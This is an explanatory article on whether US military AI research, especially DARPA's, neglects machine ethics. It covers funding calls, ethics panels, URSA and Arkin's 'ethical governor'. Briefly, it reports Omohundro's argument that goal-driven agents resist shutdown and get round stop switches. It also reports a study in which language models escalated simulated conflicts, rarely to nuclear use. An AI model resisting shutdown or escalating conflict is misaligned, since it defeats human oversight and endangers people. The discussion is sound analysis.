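# Does military AI research neglect machine ethics? DARPA, "conscience" research and the safety properties that get funded

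## The claim that military AI research has no conscience programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays for high-risk research on behalf of the US military. It is part of the Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which has also been called the Department of War since September 2025. DARPA was founded in 1958 and runs no laboratories. Its staff choose the problems, and universities and companies work on them under contract. DARPA money helped develop stealth aircraft and the internet. The agency's job is to "create and prevent strategic surprise", a phrase quoted in a Time article adapted from the book *The Pentagon's Brain*.

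Artificial intelligence has been one of DARPA's main interests since the 1960s. Critics say the agency has funded machines that see, reason, learn and move like people, but not machines that would avoid doing wrong.

Machine ethics is research on making a machine's own choices conform to moral or legal norms. It doesn't cover the ethics of the people who use the machine, such as a rule that a colonel must approve every strike. Conscience research is the narrower effort to make a machine recognise that an action would be wrong and hold back from it. Work on a targeting program that identifies an ambulance and holds fire would qualify, whether or not the program has anything like guilt or an inner voice.

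### Where the claim comes from

Most elements of this claim appear in *Our Final Invention* (2013), a popular book in which the writer and film-maker James Barrat warns that artificial intelligence could drive humanity to extinction. In his first chapter he names DARPA, alongside Google and several smaller firms, as a builder of "cognitive architectures", designs that combine abilities such as perception, memory and reasoning in one system. He says that organisations in many countries are working towards human-level machines "with insufficient safeguards". He counts 56 countries that have battlefield robots or are developing them, and adds that discussions of ethics and advances in the technology mostly happen "in different worlds". Barrat does not say in that chapter that DARPA funds no ethics research, so a reader would have to infer it from these statements.

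Readers met the claim in, among other places, a newspaper review of the book that names DARPA and was excerpted on the website 3 Quarks Daily. It appears to be the philosopher Stephen Cave's review of several books on superintelligence for the Financial Times. Another site, Afflictor, reprinted a passage by Cave that does not mention DARPA. It covers the "intelligence explosion", the idea that a machine slightly cleverer than people would design a still cleverer one, and so on. It is unclear whether Cave, Barrat or somebody earlier first made the claim about DARPA.

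A joking version of the claim is older than the book. When DARPA announced Mind's Eye, a machine vision programme, in 2010, Engadget's *DARPA sets sights on cameras that understand* listed the robot parts being sought: IBM was working on the brains, DARPA had put out a request for information about skin, and now the agency wanted eyes. The item ended by asking for "a few Prime Directives" in the start-up file, presumably a reference to the built-in rules in the film *RoboCop*. The line was a passing joke, but it makes the same complaint, that every part of the robot is being funded except the part that would make it refuse.

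*Relying on the Kindness of Machines?* (Eshelman and Derrick, 2015) raised a related worry in *Joint Force Quarterly*, a military journal published by the National Defense University. Their concern extended beyond weapons to "goal-driven agents", systems with sensors, a goal and some means of acting on the world, which they feared might come to work against people without any hostile intent. They drew on Stephen Omohundro, who argues that such a system will resist being switched off and will acquire resources unless its designers take special precautions. After describing DARPA's contests for driverless vehicles, robots and automated cyber defence, they asked for a Pentagon working group on such agents and for basic research into "codifying ethics and moral behavior into machine logic". Their call for basic research suggests a gap, but they never say that DARPA has no such work.

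The journal article cites Barrat's book repeatedly in its notes, and its title echoes his claim that if we fail to develop a science of coexisting with smart machines, we will have to rely on their kindness. The two sources are therefore not independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Neither is based on a search of what the Pentagon was funding.

### What DARPA measured when it copied human abilities

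An omission by DARPA would matter more than the same omission by most funders. In *DARPA's Impact on AI*, a history written partly from the inside, Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020) argue that AI researchers left to themselves stay in their specialities, and usually build whole systems only when an outside sponsor provides a big challenge and a lot of money. DARPA has done this several times, from Shakey, a robot that pushed boxes around a few rooms between 1966 and 1972, to the desert races that produced the first self-driving cars. If the field will not take up conscience unprompted either, DARPA is an obvious candidate to sponsor the work.

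According to the same history, an intelligent agent must perceive, hold beliefs about the world and about other agents, reason from them, learn, act and communicate. The beliefs that matter are those relevant to the agent's "survival and success in achieving its goals". Nothing on this list concerns goals that the agent ought not to pursue, or means that it ought not to use. One could reply that the list covers the components of intelligence and that morality is a separate matter, but the critics object to roughly that separation.

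Six programmes show how the list turned into contracts.

BICA, short for Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures, began in October 2005, with a first phase due to end in November 2006. It aimed to use psychology and brain science to build software that perceives, reasons and learns more as people do. According to Neurology Reviews' *Artificial Intelligence Merges With Neuroscience*, DARPA hoped that teams in a second phase would build and test fuller models within four to five years. Randall O'Reilly, who led a team at the University of Colorado, described his group's tests, which came from laboratory psychology: recognising 100 everyday objects at varying sizes and angles, sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning, and the Stroop task, in which the subject names the colour of the ink and ignores the word it spells. The card and colour tasks measure a kind of restraint, since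 the subject has to suppress a habitual answer, but that answer is incorrect rather than immoral. Mark Gluck of Rutgers University, who led another team, spoke of systems that could "replace soldiers in the battlefield in many situations". Dave Gunning, the DARPA manager in charge (and a co-author of the 2020 history), described a more modest aim of building skilled software for specific applications, not a machine that thinks like a person.

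The Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL) was part of the same push into cognitive systems that DARPA launched in 2002. The goal was a software assistant for intellectual tasks that would improve through use. More than 100 university researchers and students and more than 20 research institutions worked on machine learning, reasoning, perception and dialogue. Looking back, Brachman, Gunning and Burke point to Apple's Siri as the result, which implies judging a programme by whether people adopt its product.

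SyNAPSE, which began in 2008, was a hardware programme. IBM, the research company HRL and their university subcontractors tried to build electronics that process information as brain tissue does, without moving it between a memory and a processor. A 2013 commentary in USNI News enthusiastically credited DARPA with building "the functioning structure of a mammalian brain", but it gives no test that the hardware had to pass. It does say that autonomous machines could cause legal trouble by straying into foreign airspace, breaking the rules of navigation or accidentally killing someone with no operator to hold responsible. But it treats these as problems for whoever deploys the machines, not for the chip's designers.

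DARPA's Mind's Eye programme was meant to produce a "smart camera" that could recognise objects and describe what they were doing and why. When Engadget wrote about it, DARPA had neither funding nor a formal call for proposals in place, so there were no performance criteria to examine. A camera that could tell why a man was digging, whether to make a ditch or to bury a bomb, would help a drone find the bomber as much as it would help it spare the ditch-digger.

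DARPA opened its Robotics Challenge in 2012 and held the finals in 2015, seeking robots that could work in a disaster zone. Contestants had to show, among other things, partial autonomy in carrying out an operator's commands. The purpose was arguably humanitarian, but DARPA scored the robots on physical tasks such as clearing debris. SCHAFT, a team that Google has acquired, scored highest at the trials in December 2013. Eshelman and Derrick report that nine DARPA-funded teams and two self-funded teams were still competing in May 2014.

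Machine Common Sense, which DARPA announced in October 2018, has the most fully described measures of the six. Gunning, again the manager, thought the lack of common sense was perhaps the main barrier between narrow AI and more general AI. Space War's *Teaching machines common sense reasoning* (2018) describes two strands of work. In the first, researchers would build models that learn about objects, places and agents as infants do, and would score them against milestones from developmental psychology at three levels: predicting what happens next, learning from experience, and solving problems. In the second, they would build a store of everyday knowledge by reading the web, then test it on a benchmark from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence meant to represent what an average adult knows. The benchmark may well test whether a machine knows that fire burns people, but it doesn't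 measure whether the machine would keep people away from fire.

None of the measures in these accounts concerned harm. The evidence for this is strongest for Machine Common Sense and reasonably strong for the Robotics Challenge. For BICA it comes from one team's tests, and for PAL, SyNAPSE and Mind's Eye it comes from stated aims and results, without a scoring sheet. Contracts can also contain milestones that are never mentioned in press notices. But if avoiding harm had been a main goal of any of the six programmes, DARPA would have had good reason to advertise it.

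Two older cases complicate the claim a little. In the 1980s DARPA funded the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeled robot that crossed open country at about 5 kilometres an hour. Its test conductor had a dead-man switch to halt it if it went off course. Stanley, the Stanford car that won DARPA's desert race in 2005, carried a wireless emergency stop. The builders of both vehicles did think about harm, and they dealt with it as engineers on a test range do, by giving a person a way to stop the machine.

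The Pilot's Associate, another DARPA project of the 1980s, came closer to a research result. It was meant to be a "virtual backseater" for fighter pilots, planning manoeuvres and the use of weapons. When the Lockheed team first connected its five expert systems (programs that encode a specialist's rules), each followed its own strategy and the pilot got contradictory advice. The team fixed this with a shared graph of plans and goals that linked everything the machine proposed to what the pilot was trying to do. The engineers had to make the machine serve a human's intent because the aircraft was useless otherwise. Some of what one would want from a safe machine is therefore developed just to make it work, and it is fair to ask how much in each programme in this field.

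A better defence of the ability programmes draws on an example from Barrat, in which someone tells a robot to put a little dimethylmercury in Charlie's shampoo. Only a machine that knows dimethylmercury is a poison could see that the order would kill him. A machine cannot hold back from a wrong that it fails to recognise, and recognition takes perception, common sense and some grasp of what other agents want. On this view, BICA and Machine Common Sense laid foundations on which conscience research could later build. The argument does show that ability is necessary, but the same knowledge of poisons would also make the robot better at murder. The robot also needs something that leads it to refuse once it recognises a wrong, and none of the six programmes set out to study that.

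### Three charges under one complaint

People who say that the military neglects machine ethics may mean that it does no research on the subject, too little, or the wrong kind. Evidence that settles one of these claims does not settle the others.

The boldest version of the claim is that no such research exists, which is the easiest to refute because one funded project is enough. It was already false of the US military as a whole when Barrat's book came out, because the Army had paid for software known as the "ethical governor". It became false of DARPA no later than ASIMOV, the agency's programme for measuring the ethics of autonomous weapons. Outsiders also couldn't prove the claim, because they can't rule out secret work. The article in Time questions the purpose of DARPA's classified brain research and notes that the public hears about a classified programme only later, if at all. A secret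 ethics programme does seem less likely than a secret weapon, though, because DARPA would gain so much by announcing its ethics work.

Critics who say there is too little military research on machine ethics need to say what they are comparing it with. A few million dollars might be a lot compared with the Pentagon's spending on philosophy and almost nothing compared with its spending on autonomy. How much would be enough also depends on how hard one thinks the problem is. Eshelman and Derrick fit best among these critics, since they ask for research to begin in earnest but don't claim that none exists.

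The wrong-kind charge is the hardest to test because it concerns the content of a machine's ethics. Suppose a programme produced a weapon that always followed its rules of engagement (the orders stating when a unit may use force). A general would call the weapon ethical. A critic might call it obedient and argue that obeying military values is different from avoiding harm, since the weapon would follow bad rules just as reliably.

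Critics also face a difficulty, because a weapon cannot have avoiding harm as its overriding rule. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, under which a robot may not injure a human being, would prevent a weapon from doing what it is for. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, forbids attacks on civilians but permits an attack that will foreseeably kill some of them incidentally, so long as their deaths are not excessive relative to the military advantage. Anyone who wants a military machine with a conscience must therefore say whether that conscience should require more than the law does and, if so, on whose authority. Most versions of the complaint do not address this.

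Some opponents of autonomous weapons would not make this complaint in any form. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who has argued the case before the United Nations, holds that "robots should not be given the authority to kill humans". On that view, more funding for machine conscience would not solve the problem, and could do harm if it made such weapons look respectable. Sharkey's argument is about whether to build the weapons at all, which a survey of research programmes cannot settle.

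### Nine properties to look for

"Conscience" is too vague a term to check against a contract. A safety property is a testable statement of what a system must do or never do, and nine such properties cover most of what a commander, lawyer or bystander might ask of an armed machine.

| Property | What a test would check |
| --- | --- |
| Lawful targeting | The machine attacks only fighters and military objects, and holds fire when it cannot tell |
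| Proportionate force | Expected harm to civilians is not excessive beside the military gain |
| Refusing unlawful orders | The machine declines an order that the law forbids, whoever gives it |
| Following commander's intent | Where orders do not cover a case, the machine serves the stated purpose of the operation |
| Being stoppable | A person can halt the machine at any time, and it does nothing to make this harder |
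| Reliability in new conditions | Behaviour stays within bounds in weather, terrain or crowds that were absent from development |
| Resistance to attack | An enemy cannot fool the sensors, corrupt the data or seize the controls |
| Intelligibility | The people in charge can find out why the machine chose as it did, in time to use the answer |
| Not escalating a conflict | The machine does not start or widen a fight that no commander has chosen |

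Several of these properties have little to do with morality in the usual sense. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a review essay for Air University Press that covers Barrat's book, Berke remarks that nobody needs a doomsday scenario to see how difficult it is to build safety and security into digital tools. Sharkey's own list of what could go wrong with a robot weapon consists mostly of coding errors, malfunctions, lost communications and enemy cyber-attacks. A machine that kills the wrong people because of a software fault does as much harm as one with bad values. Machines also need to be stoppable because they can malfunction, though Omohundro's argument about goals adds another reason, which is that a machine pursuing an objective may have cause to get round the switch.

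The properties can also conflict. If a machine can refuse its commander's orders on legal grounds, every mistake it makes about the law becomes a failure to follow the commander's intent. An enemy who learns that the machine will not fire on ambulances has a reason to paint red crosses on trucks, so enemies can exploit a machine that has scruples but cannot resist deception. A funder who wants all nine properties has to pay for work on how they fit together as well as on each one.

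The nine properties also differ in whom they benefit. Resistance to attack, reliability and obedience to intent are as useful to an army bent on atrocity as to one that keeps the law, and any military would pay for them out of self-interest. Lawful targeting and proportionate force hold the machine to a standard that protects people on the other side. Refusing unlawful orders goes further, because it is the only property that requires the machine to disobey the person commanding it. It is the closest of the nine to what people ordinarily mean by a conscience, and the one a military customer has least reason to order. DARPA's earlier projects touched on some of the others, with the switch on the land vehicle, the pilot's goals in the Pilot's Associate, and the hope that common sense would help machines to behave "reasonably in unforeseen situations". None of these projects included a machine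 that could refuse orders from its own side.

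## How a defence research call decides what is studied

Programme managers have most of the power to decide whether a safety property gets on DARPA's agenda. Crootof (2024), in *Front- and Back-End Accountability for Military AI*, lists what they control: which problems get money, what counts as success, which performers (the companies and universities under contract) do the work, which designs survive, and how the results reach a user. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, wrote this while she was DARPA's first visiting scholar on ethics, though in a personal capacity. The director and deputy director name broad areas of interest, but Windham, in *Some Questions about the DARPA Model*, calls the agency mostly "bottom-up". DARPA may therefore lack a programme on some subject because no manager proposed one, rather than because it has a policy against it.

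A manager who wanted to fund research on machines that refuse unlawful orders would have to get the idea through a proposal, a public call, a set of numerical tests, a round of cuts and a hand-over to the military. It could be dropped at any of these stages even if no one objected to it on principle.

### The Heilmeier questions

Managers proposing a DARPA programme must still answer eight questions from George Heilmeier, who directed the agency from 1975 to 1977. The questions are listed in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*. Managers must explain, without jargon, what the programme is meant to do, how this is done today and where current practice falls short, and what is new about the approach. They must also say who cares about the work, what the risks are, how much it will cost, how long it will take, and what the mid-term and final "exams" will be.

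A manager proposing a programme on refusal could answer some of these questions well. The limits of current practice are clear, because refusal now depends on soldiers and an autonomous weapon removes them. "Who cares?" is harder to answer, because the people with most to gain are civilians on the other side, who are not DARPA's customers. The exams are harder still, because the manager would need a set of test orders and an agreed answer for each. Lawyers would agree about an order to shoot prisoners, but they might well disagree about a strike that would destroy a radar and probably kill four people living next to it.

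Whether the question about risks covers a safety property depends on how the manager reads it. Crootof's example is a silent submarine drive that moves water with magnets. Read narrowly, the risks are that the magnets will be too weak or that the electrodes will corrode. A broader reading also includes harm to sea life and the chance of setting off mines. The manager of the real programme, PUMP, had taken the broad view before Crootof arrived and had planned research on how far the magnetic fields would reach, but the wording of the question did not require this.

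The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a younger agency that applies DARPA's methods to medicine, expanded DARPA's list of eight questions to ten. It added one about fair access and another about how a programme might be misperceived or misused (ARPA-H, 2024). A question about misuse would still bring safety in only as a limit on some other goal. Machine refusal becomes the goal only if a manager names it in answer to the first question.

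### Writing the call

After approving a programme, DARPA publishes a solicitation, usually a broad agency announcement, which states the problem, the metrics and the terms. In its guide for staff, DARPA (2023) allows these announcements for research but not for buying a specific system, and only where staff can reasonably expect meaningful proposals that take varied approaches. If few laboratories work on machine refusal, a programme manager may struggle to show that a call would draw varied proposals, and without a call few laboratories have a reason to start working on it.

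Reviewers must judge proposals on scientific and technical merit, contribution to DARPA's mission, and realistic costs. Managers may add other criteria, so a manager could include civilian harm, but the guide doesn't require it. The call also has a section for special considerations, such as experiments on human subjects and the use of animals, where the aim is to protect people and animals during the research. None of DARPA's examples concerns people whom the finished machine might hurt, though technical offices may add topics.

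Outsiders can influence a call before it is final. DARPA often holds a meeting for possible bidders, and the guide encourages managers to circulate a draft for comment. A researcher who thinks a property is missing can argue for it then. After publication, a bidder could still offer unrequested safety work, but it would add to the price, and reviewers would have no particular reason to credit it.

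The call for Mind's Eye, DARPA's smart-camera programme, required one safety property and left out others. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examine the March 2010 version in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*. The camera had to recognise actions such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint, learn them from a few labelled examples, infer events it had not seen and predict what would come next. It also had to explain its reasoning by showing the relevant stretch of video. Intelligibility was therefore a requirement, presumably because an alert is of little use to an analyst who cannot check it. In one example, a boy carries an object towards a soldier, and the camera should predict that he will hand it over. Widder and colleagues point out that in a real war the soldier might shoot him. The programme did not cover what a soldier would do with a wrong prediction.

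### Numbers, cuts and customers

DARPA's Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy programme (URSA) had to define harm in a way engineers could use. DARPA's *Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy* describes the aim as detecting hostile people in cities before US troops met them, while leaving humans to decide how to respond. A drone would approach a stranger, deliver a warning and watch the reaction, perhaps several times. Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root, who ran the programme, compared this to a traffic checkpoint. Soldiers who see a van coming at 55 miles an hour have about 15 seconds to decide whether it holds explosives or children. They learn a little if the driver ignores a stop sign, and more if the driver also ignores a flare.

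Each of these probes can itself do harm. In an interview for FCW's *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (2019), Root ranked the possible harm from warning shots well above that from a spoken message, and admitted that the drones might terrorise the population. He said that a scale for such harms existed only in theory, and that "the performers just want a number". He didn't expect the number to be right, only better than nothing. A harm that nobody can express as a number is hard to build into a system that chooses by calculation, and just as hard to score when DARPA compares teams. Years later, DARPA set out to devise measures for ethics itself in its ASIMOV programme.

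The scores matter because teams can be dropped. URSA began with four companies, on contracts worth $22.6 million in total, and DARPA planned to keep about two after 18 months. If one team found gunmen a little faster and another frightened fewer bystanders, a score based only on speed would favour the first, and the money the second had spent on sparing bystanders would not help it stay. Nothing suggests that URSA scored teams this way, and Root plainly cared about bystanders, but any contest that leaves a harm out of its score gives teams an incentive to neglect that harm.

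A useful research result still needs someone to adopt it. In *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how DARPA's results reach military users. DARPA completed 150 programmes between fiscal years 2010 and 2014, but it tracked outcomes so inconsistently that GAO could not say how many had delivered results to those users. In a random sample of ten programmes, the two factors that mattered most were military or commercial demand for the technology and a link to a subject of lasting interest to DARPA. Both were usually visible at the start. The sample is small, but the finding fits the obvious worry about refusal, that no unit is asking for it.

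GAO also found that DARPA treats the hand-over as secondary to invention, and that its programme reviews did not regularly examine plans for it. GAO recommended that they do so, but the Pentagon disagreed, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. DARPA's priority on invention gives unpopular ideas some chance of funding, since a manager can support work that no commander has requested. But such work may go no further than papers once the money stops, typically after three to five years.

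### Basic research and the battlefield

The Pentagon divides its research and development money into eight categories, three of which cover science and early technology. Basic research (6.1) is systematic study with no particular product in mind. Applied research (6.2) works towards a known military need. In advanced technology development (6.3), engineers build components and test them in prototypes. Widder and colleagues, drawing on the Congressional Research Service, report that in 2022 basic and applied research together received less than 10% of the Pentagon's research and development money, and that basic research received about a third as much as applied. Basic research therefore received at most about 2.5%.

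A mathematician with a 6.1 grant can study how to guarantee a learning machine's behaviour without mentioning a weapon. Under 6.3, someone has to demonstrate the guarantee on a particular vehicle at a test range, and that work competes with everything else the vehicle's owners want. A property worked out in theory can therefore still be dropped for lack of an engineering budget.

Many academics also treat the line between 6.1 and the rest as a moral one, and accept basic-research money because they believe it has nothing to do with weapons. Widder and colleagues set out to test this. They collected 46,175 solicitations from grants.gov, a public government database, kept the 9,292 that came from the Pentagon, and narrowed these to the 7,187 PDF files, which date from late 2007 to late 2023. To choose which documents to read closely, they used a search engine, a program that grouped near-identical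 titles to find calls reissued year after year, and a statistical model that sorts text into topics.

Calls for basic research contain many references to military purposes. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, which funds "blue sky" research by university scientists, defines basic research as having no specific application in mind. But it also requires the work to relate to long-term national security needs, and one of its aims is to train students for the defence workforce. An Army call for historically Black colleges lists aiming artillery as a possible use of its research on laser sensing. Widder and colleagues conclude that the "basic research" label lets scientists avoid moral questions that the calls raise.

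They also noticed a recurring argument that they call the "one small problem" caveat. Call writers praise a method, admit that it fails under realistic conditions and ask for research to fix the failure. A 2018 Pentagon call referred to the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, and several calls barred proposals that used it. By 2020 and 2021, the calls presented AI as inevitable while acknowledging many of the same flaws.

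In 2022 DARPA announced a programme on combining machine learning with logical reasoning, because high levels of autonomy had stayed out of reach. In the call, DARPA described trust as key to the Pentagon's success in adopting autonomous systems. Calls like this make room for research on reliability, because the military needs it before it can use the machines it wants. Research on machines that refuse orders is unlikely to get in on the same grounds, because few commanders want such machines.

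The study has limits, some of which Widder and colleagues acknowledge. A solicitation describes what an agency hopes for, but it doesn't show who won the money, what they did with it or whether any of the work reached a battlefield. Widder and colleagues say that examining contracts would deepen the study. They offer their examples as indicative and give no figure for how many basic-research calls mention fighting. The corpus would also miss any call that DARPA posted on a contracting website but not on grants.gov. The study doesn't compare military funders with civilian ones, who also ask applicants to promise useful results. Widder and colleagues write openly as critics of American militarism. Despite these limits, their quotations establish that many calls for basic research name military ends.

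### How free are the scientists?

Defenders of this funding reply that a paragraph about national security in a call or proposal changes little in the laboratory, because scientists write what the funder likes and then carry on as before. DARPA says in *Structured for innovation* that its awards for fundamental research carry no publication restrictions, export controls or citizenship requirements. Carnegie Mellon University, which gets 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon, requires by default that its academics remain free to publish such work. A National Academies committee observed in *Emerging and Readily Available Technologies and National Security* (2014) that proposals for basic research do not usually mention particular applications.

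Researchers can be free to publish without being free to choose the question, so the reply only partly answers the charge. But Widder and colleagues themselves give some evidence that researchers also influence the funder. New techniques, including deep learning and later the paired networks used to generate images, appeared in the calls shortly after they became prominent among academics. In those cases the funder followed the scientists, which is why Widder and colleagues call the relationship "mutual enlistment".

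*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used data from the National Institutes of Health, which fund American medical research, to study how scientists respond to targeted money. It found that it takes a substantial sum to get a scientist to change research direction even slightly. If AI researchers respond similarly, a defence call will not easily turn a computer vision researcher into a weapons researcher or an ethicist. But AI researchers may switch topics more easily, since many of them need only new data and computer time.

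Funding can also change a field without changing what anyone studies. Widder and colleagues cite earlier work by Gururaja and others on natural language processing, where the Pentagon switched from long-term funding to funding tied to benchmarks. The switch changed how the whole field worked. This may be the larger effect on machine ethics, because a funder that pays for measurable progress favours the parts of ethics that can be scored.

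This weakens the idea that DARPA alone decides what AI researchers neglect. If calls follow academic fashion, a conscience programme is missing partly because too few academics were working on the subject for a manager to notice.

### What an ethics panel can change

DARPA usually brings ethics into a programme through advisers on ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI). They consider what people should build and how people should use it. Their work becomes machine ethics only when their advice is turned into a requirement on the machine's own behaviour.

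In 2010 DARPA asked the National Academies how to think through such questions. Their committee reported in 2014 and called on agencies to screen every proposed project, including classified ones, review those that raised concerns, monitor all projects as they went on, involve the public where needed and periodically check that the process was working. In one version, applicants would answer a question about the ethical issues in their research, and a staff member would then sort the proposals. The agency could slow down a troubling project, change it or pay for a parallel study of its effects instead of cancelling it.

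The committee wanted all this to have a "light footprint". It feared that heavy rules would become checklists that people follow without thinking, and it guessed that the sorting would rarely if ever take up one employee's full time. That is modest for an agency with a budget of nearly $3 billion, as DARPA had in 2015. The committee also pointed to a stronger model from engineering companies, where quality inspectors work inside a project but can report problems to a separate chain of managers. An ELSI adviser who answered to someone other than the programme manager would be similarly independent. The committee let each agency decide how to arrange this.

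It also stated openly how military ethics differs from civilian ethics. Some military research is meant to produce things that hurt people, which civilian research ordinarily is not, so the duty to avoid harm becomes a duty to avoid unnecessary harm. People who accuse the military of studying the wrong ethics are in effect objecting to this narrower duty, which an ELSI panel has accepted before it first meets.

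URSA is the best-documented case of such a panel working on a military AI programme. Lawyers, philosophers and other academics met quarterly and gave the engineers written guidance, starting before DARPA signed the contracts. In Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019), Root described this early start as a first, since ethics had previously tended to come up at the end, if at all. Five years earlier, the National Academies had recommended screening projects before funding them.

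*Day Zero Ethics for Military AI* (Daniels and Williams, 2020) shows how a legal rule becomes a design specification. Daniels and Williams worked on the legal and ethical analysis at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon. Under international humanitarian law, soldiers must treat a person of unknown status as a civilian. A machine that is unsure about somebody must therefore check with its operator before doing anything that might cause disproportionate harm. Its designers have to decide which choices the machine can make, work out how long each step takes and leave the operator enough time to think. Checking with the operator is a safety property, and it comes close to conscience research because the machine holds back when in doubt, though the operator still judges what is right and wrong.

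According to Crootof, the panel also asked for a more explainable system with a more intuitive, less biasing display. The engineers welcomed this as good engineering, and the redesign gave operators more information and options. She concludes that ethics need not reduce speed or performance, and in this case it did not. But a careful engineer might have made such welcome changes without the panel, and her account includes no recommendation that made URSA slower or weaker. Paul Scharre, a military analyst who sat on the panel, was surprised that DARPA had tried the idea on a programme that raised so few hard ethical questions. His one reservation was that he trusted machines to present facts more than to make judgements about people.

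Nearly everything known about the panel comes from people who served on it, ran the programme or received DARPA funding. They agree that it had influence, but none describes a power to stop work, and the programme manager still set the goals and chose the teams. Crootof writes that finding a harmful use "might scuttle a program", but she names none that ended this way. DARPA did cancel the Policy Analysis Market, a scheme to predict political events by letting people trade on them, but the pressure came from members of the public who disliked the idea of profiting from terrorism.

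DARPA has since given such advice a more regular place. It created a one-year post for a visiting scholar, which Crootof was the first to hold, and its director declared a "Year of ELSI". DARPA's *Taking a deeper dive into ELSI implications of new technologies and capabilities* (2024) gives three programmes as examples: the gene-editing programme Safe Genes, URSA, and In the Moment, which concerns machines that make decisions as trusted humans do. Crootof was drawing up questions that Heilmeier had left out, such as how somebody might misuse or weaponise a technology, for managers to discuss with advisers, though a manager can still decide that the answers don't matter.

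### The case of escalating language models

Some research on military AI safety starts without a defence call. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models as leaders of imaginary nations, who could negotiate, arm or attack over a series of simulated days. All five escalated in some runs, in ways that were hard to predict. Arms races were common, and in rare cases a model launched nuclear weapons. The models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. In a later experiment, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed but differed on many specific actions.

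The first study came mostly from university researchers. It is unclear whether defence money supported them or whether any defence funder has since taken up the question, so the case cannot settle whether the Pentagon neglects this property. But the usual excuses for not funding such work, that the property can't be measured and that nobody would use the result, would be weak here. Rivera and colleagues scored each action by its severity, which gives a programme manager a ready-made test, and a commander who asks a machine for options would want to know whether it tends to recommend war. Agreeing on the right score would be harder, because deterrence depends on a believable threat to escalate, and a model that never recommended force might be as unwelcome as one that always did.

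Such a programme would fit among older Pentagon calls. In 2011 the Pentagon invited research on better game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, arguing that existing models described "emotionless geniuses" rather than ordinary people with feelings. Widder and colleagues still close by arguing that military funding draws public money away from diplomacy and de-escalation. They may be right, but they do not report searching for calls on those subjects or counting what the Pentagon spends on them.

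## Restraint written as rules: the ethical governor and the Navy's moral competence project

Researchers sometimes raise a subject with the military before it requests proposals on it. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, brought up robot ethics at an Army strategy meeting about the service's heavy investment in robots. He told the magazine Communications of the ACM that he was surprised he "wasn't laughed out of the room". In 2006 he proposed a project to the Army Research Office, which gave him $300,000 over three years, far less than any of his earlier Pentagon grants.

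*Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Arkin, 2014) lists six DARPA projects among Arkin's past funding. Judging by their titles, they dealt with planning, communications, mobile robots and an unmanned combat vehicle, not ethics. He also wrote a position paper on accountable machines for a DARPA workshop in February 2009, so DARPA had a chance to hear about restraint while the Army was funding his work on it.

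Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), gives the project's aim as generating an artificial "conscience" for a robot. In the last reporting period, the grant supported only three graduate students at half time, one undergraduate and a tenth of Arkin's own time. A budget code on the report's cover suggests that the money came from the Army's basic research account.

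### How the governor decides

Arkin named the "ethical governor" after James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within safe limits. His version is software that sits between a robot's control program and its weapons. The control program proposes an action, such as firing a missile at a truck, and the governor allows or blocks it. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe it as largely a "bolt-on component".

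The designers write each rule as a constraint, either a prohibition or an obligation. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Obligations, which are orders to attack certain kinds of target, come only from the rules of engagement. Each constraint has a description in plain words for the operator and a logical form for the machine. The rule protecting cultural property, for instance, applies if the machine has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. Officers can set new rules of engagement for each mission, but nobody can change the constraints from the laws of war without two-key permission.

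Three things must hold before the governor considers an attack at all: the robot has authority to use lethal force, there is a military need, and somebody has accepted responsibility. The software then turns sensor readings, maps and outside intelligence into statements that are true or false. The test it applies to them amounts to this:

Fire only if D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ F₂ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ O₂ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ Q

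Here D means the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. F₁ to Fₘ are the active prohibitions, and all must be false. O₁ to Oₙ are the obligations, and at least one must be true. Q means the robot can find a proportionate way to attack. If any of these four conditions fails, the robot holds fire.

Under this rule, gaps in the two lists have different effects. If no obligation covers a target, the robot does not shoot, which is a cautious default. But if the designers forget a prohibition, nothing in the software makes up for it. A governor with no constraint about ambulances would permit an attack on one if the attack met the other conditions.

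The governor settles Q by searching through firing positions and the simulated drone's weapons, which were missiles and 500-pound bombs. It starts with the most effective weapon, tries each position from which that weapon would destroy the target, rejects positions that would break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the least expected collateral damage. It then compares that damage with a limit, which depends on the target's importance on a scale from one to five. The limit is no collateral damage at level one, low at level two, medium at levels three and four, and high at level five. If the best position exceeds the limit, the governor tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon is acceptable, the drone doesn't fire.

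In one simulated case, the drone had an active obligation to attack enemy convoys and found one near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a firing position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack. The artificial conscience can therefore approve an attack that may kill bystanders, which the law of war also sometimes permits.

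### Fighters in a cemetery

In Arkin's best-known test case, loosely based on a real event, a drone comes across enemy fighters attending a funeral inside a zone where it has permission to attack. The control program identifies them as fighters and proposes to open fire, as it does with every enemy it identifies in these tests.

The governor records that the target is identified, inside the zone, a gathering of troops, and near a cultural landmark, since the designers counted a cemetery as one. It then checks the prohibitions and finds that the rule on cultural property applies, so it blocks the shot without checking the obligations or searching for a proportionate weapon. It reports which rule was responsible to the robot's planning software, so that the human commander can find out.

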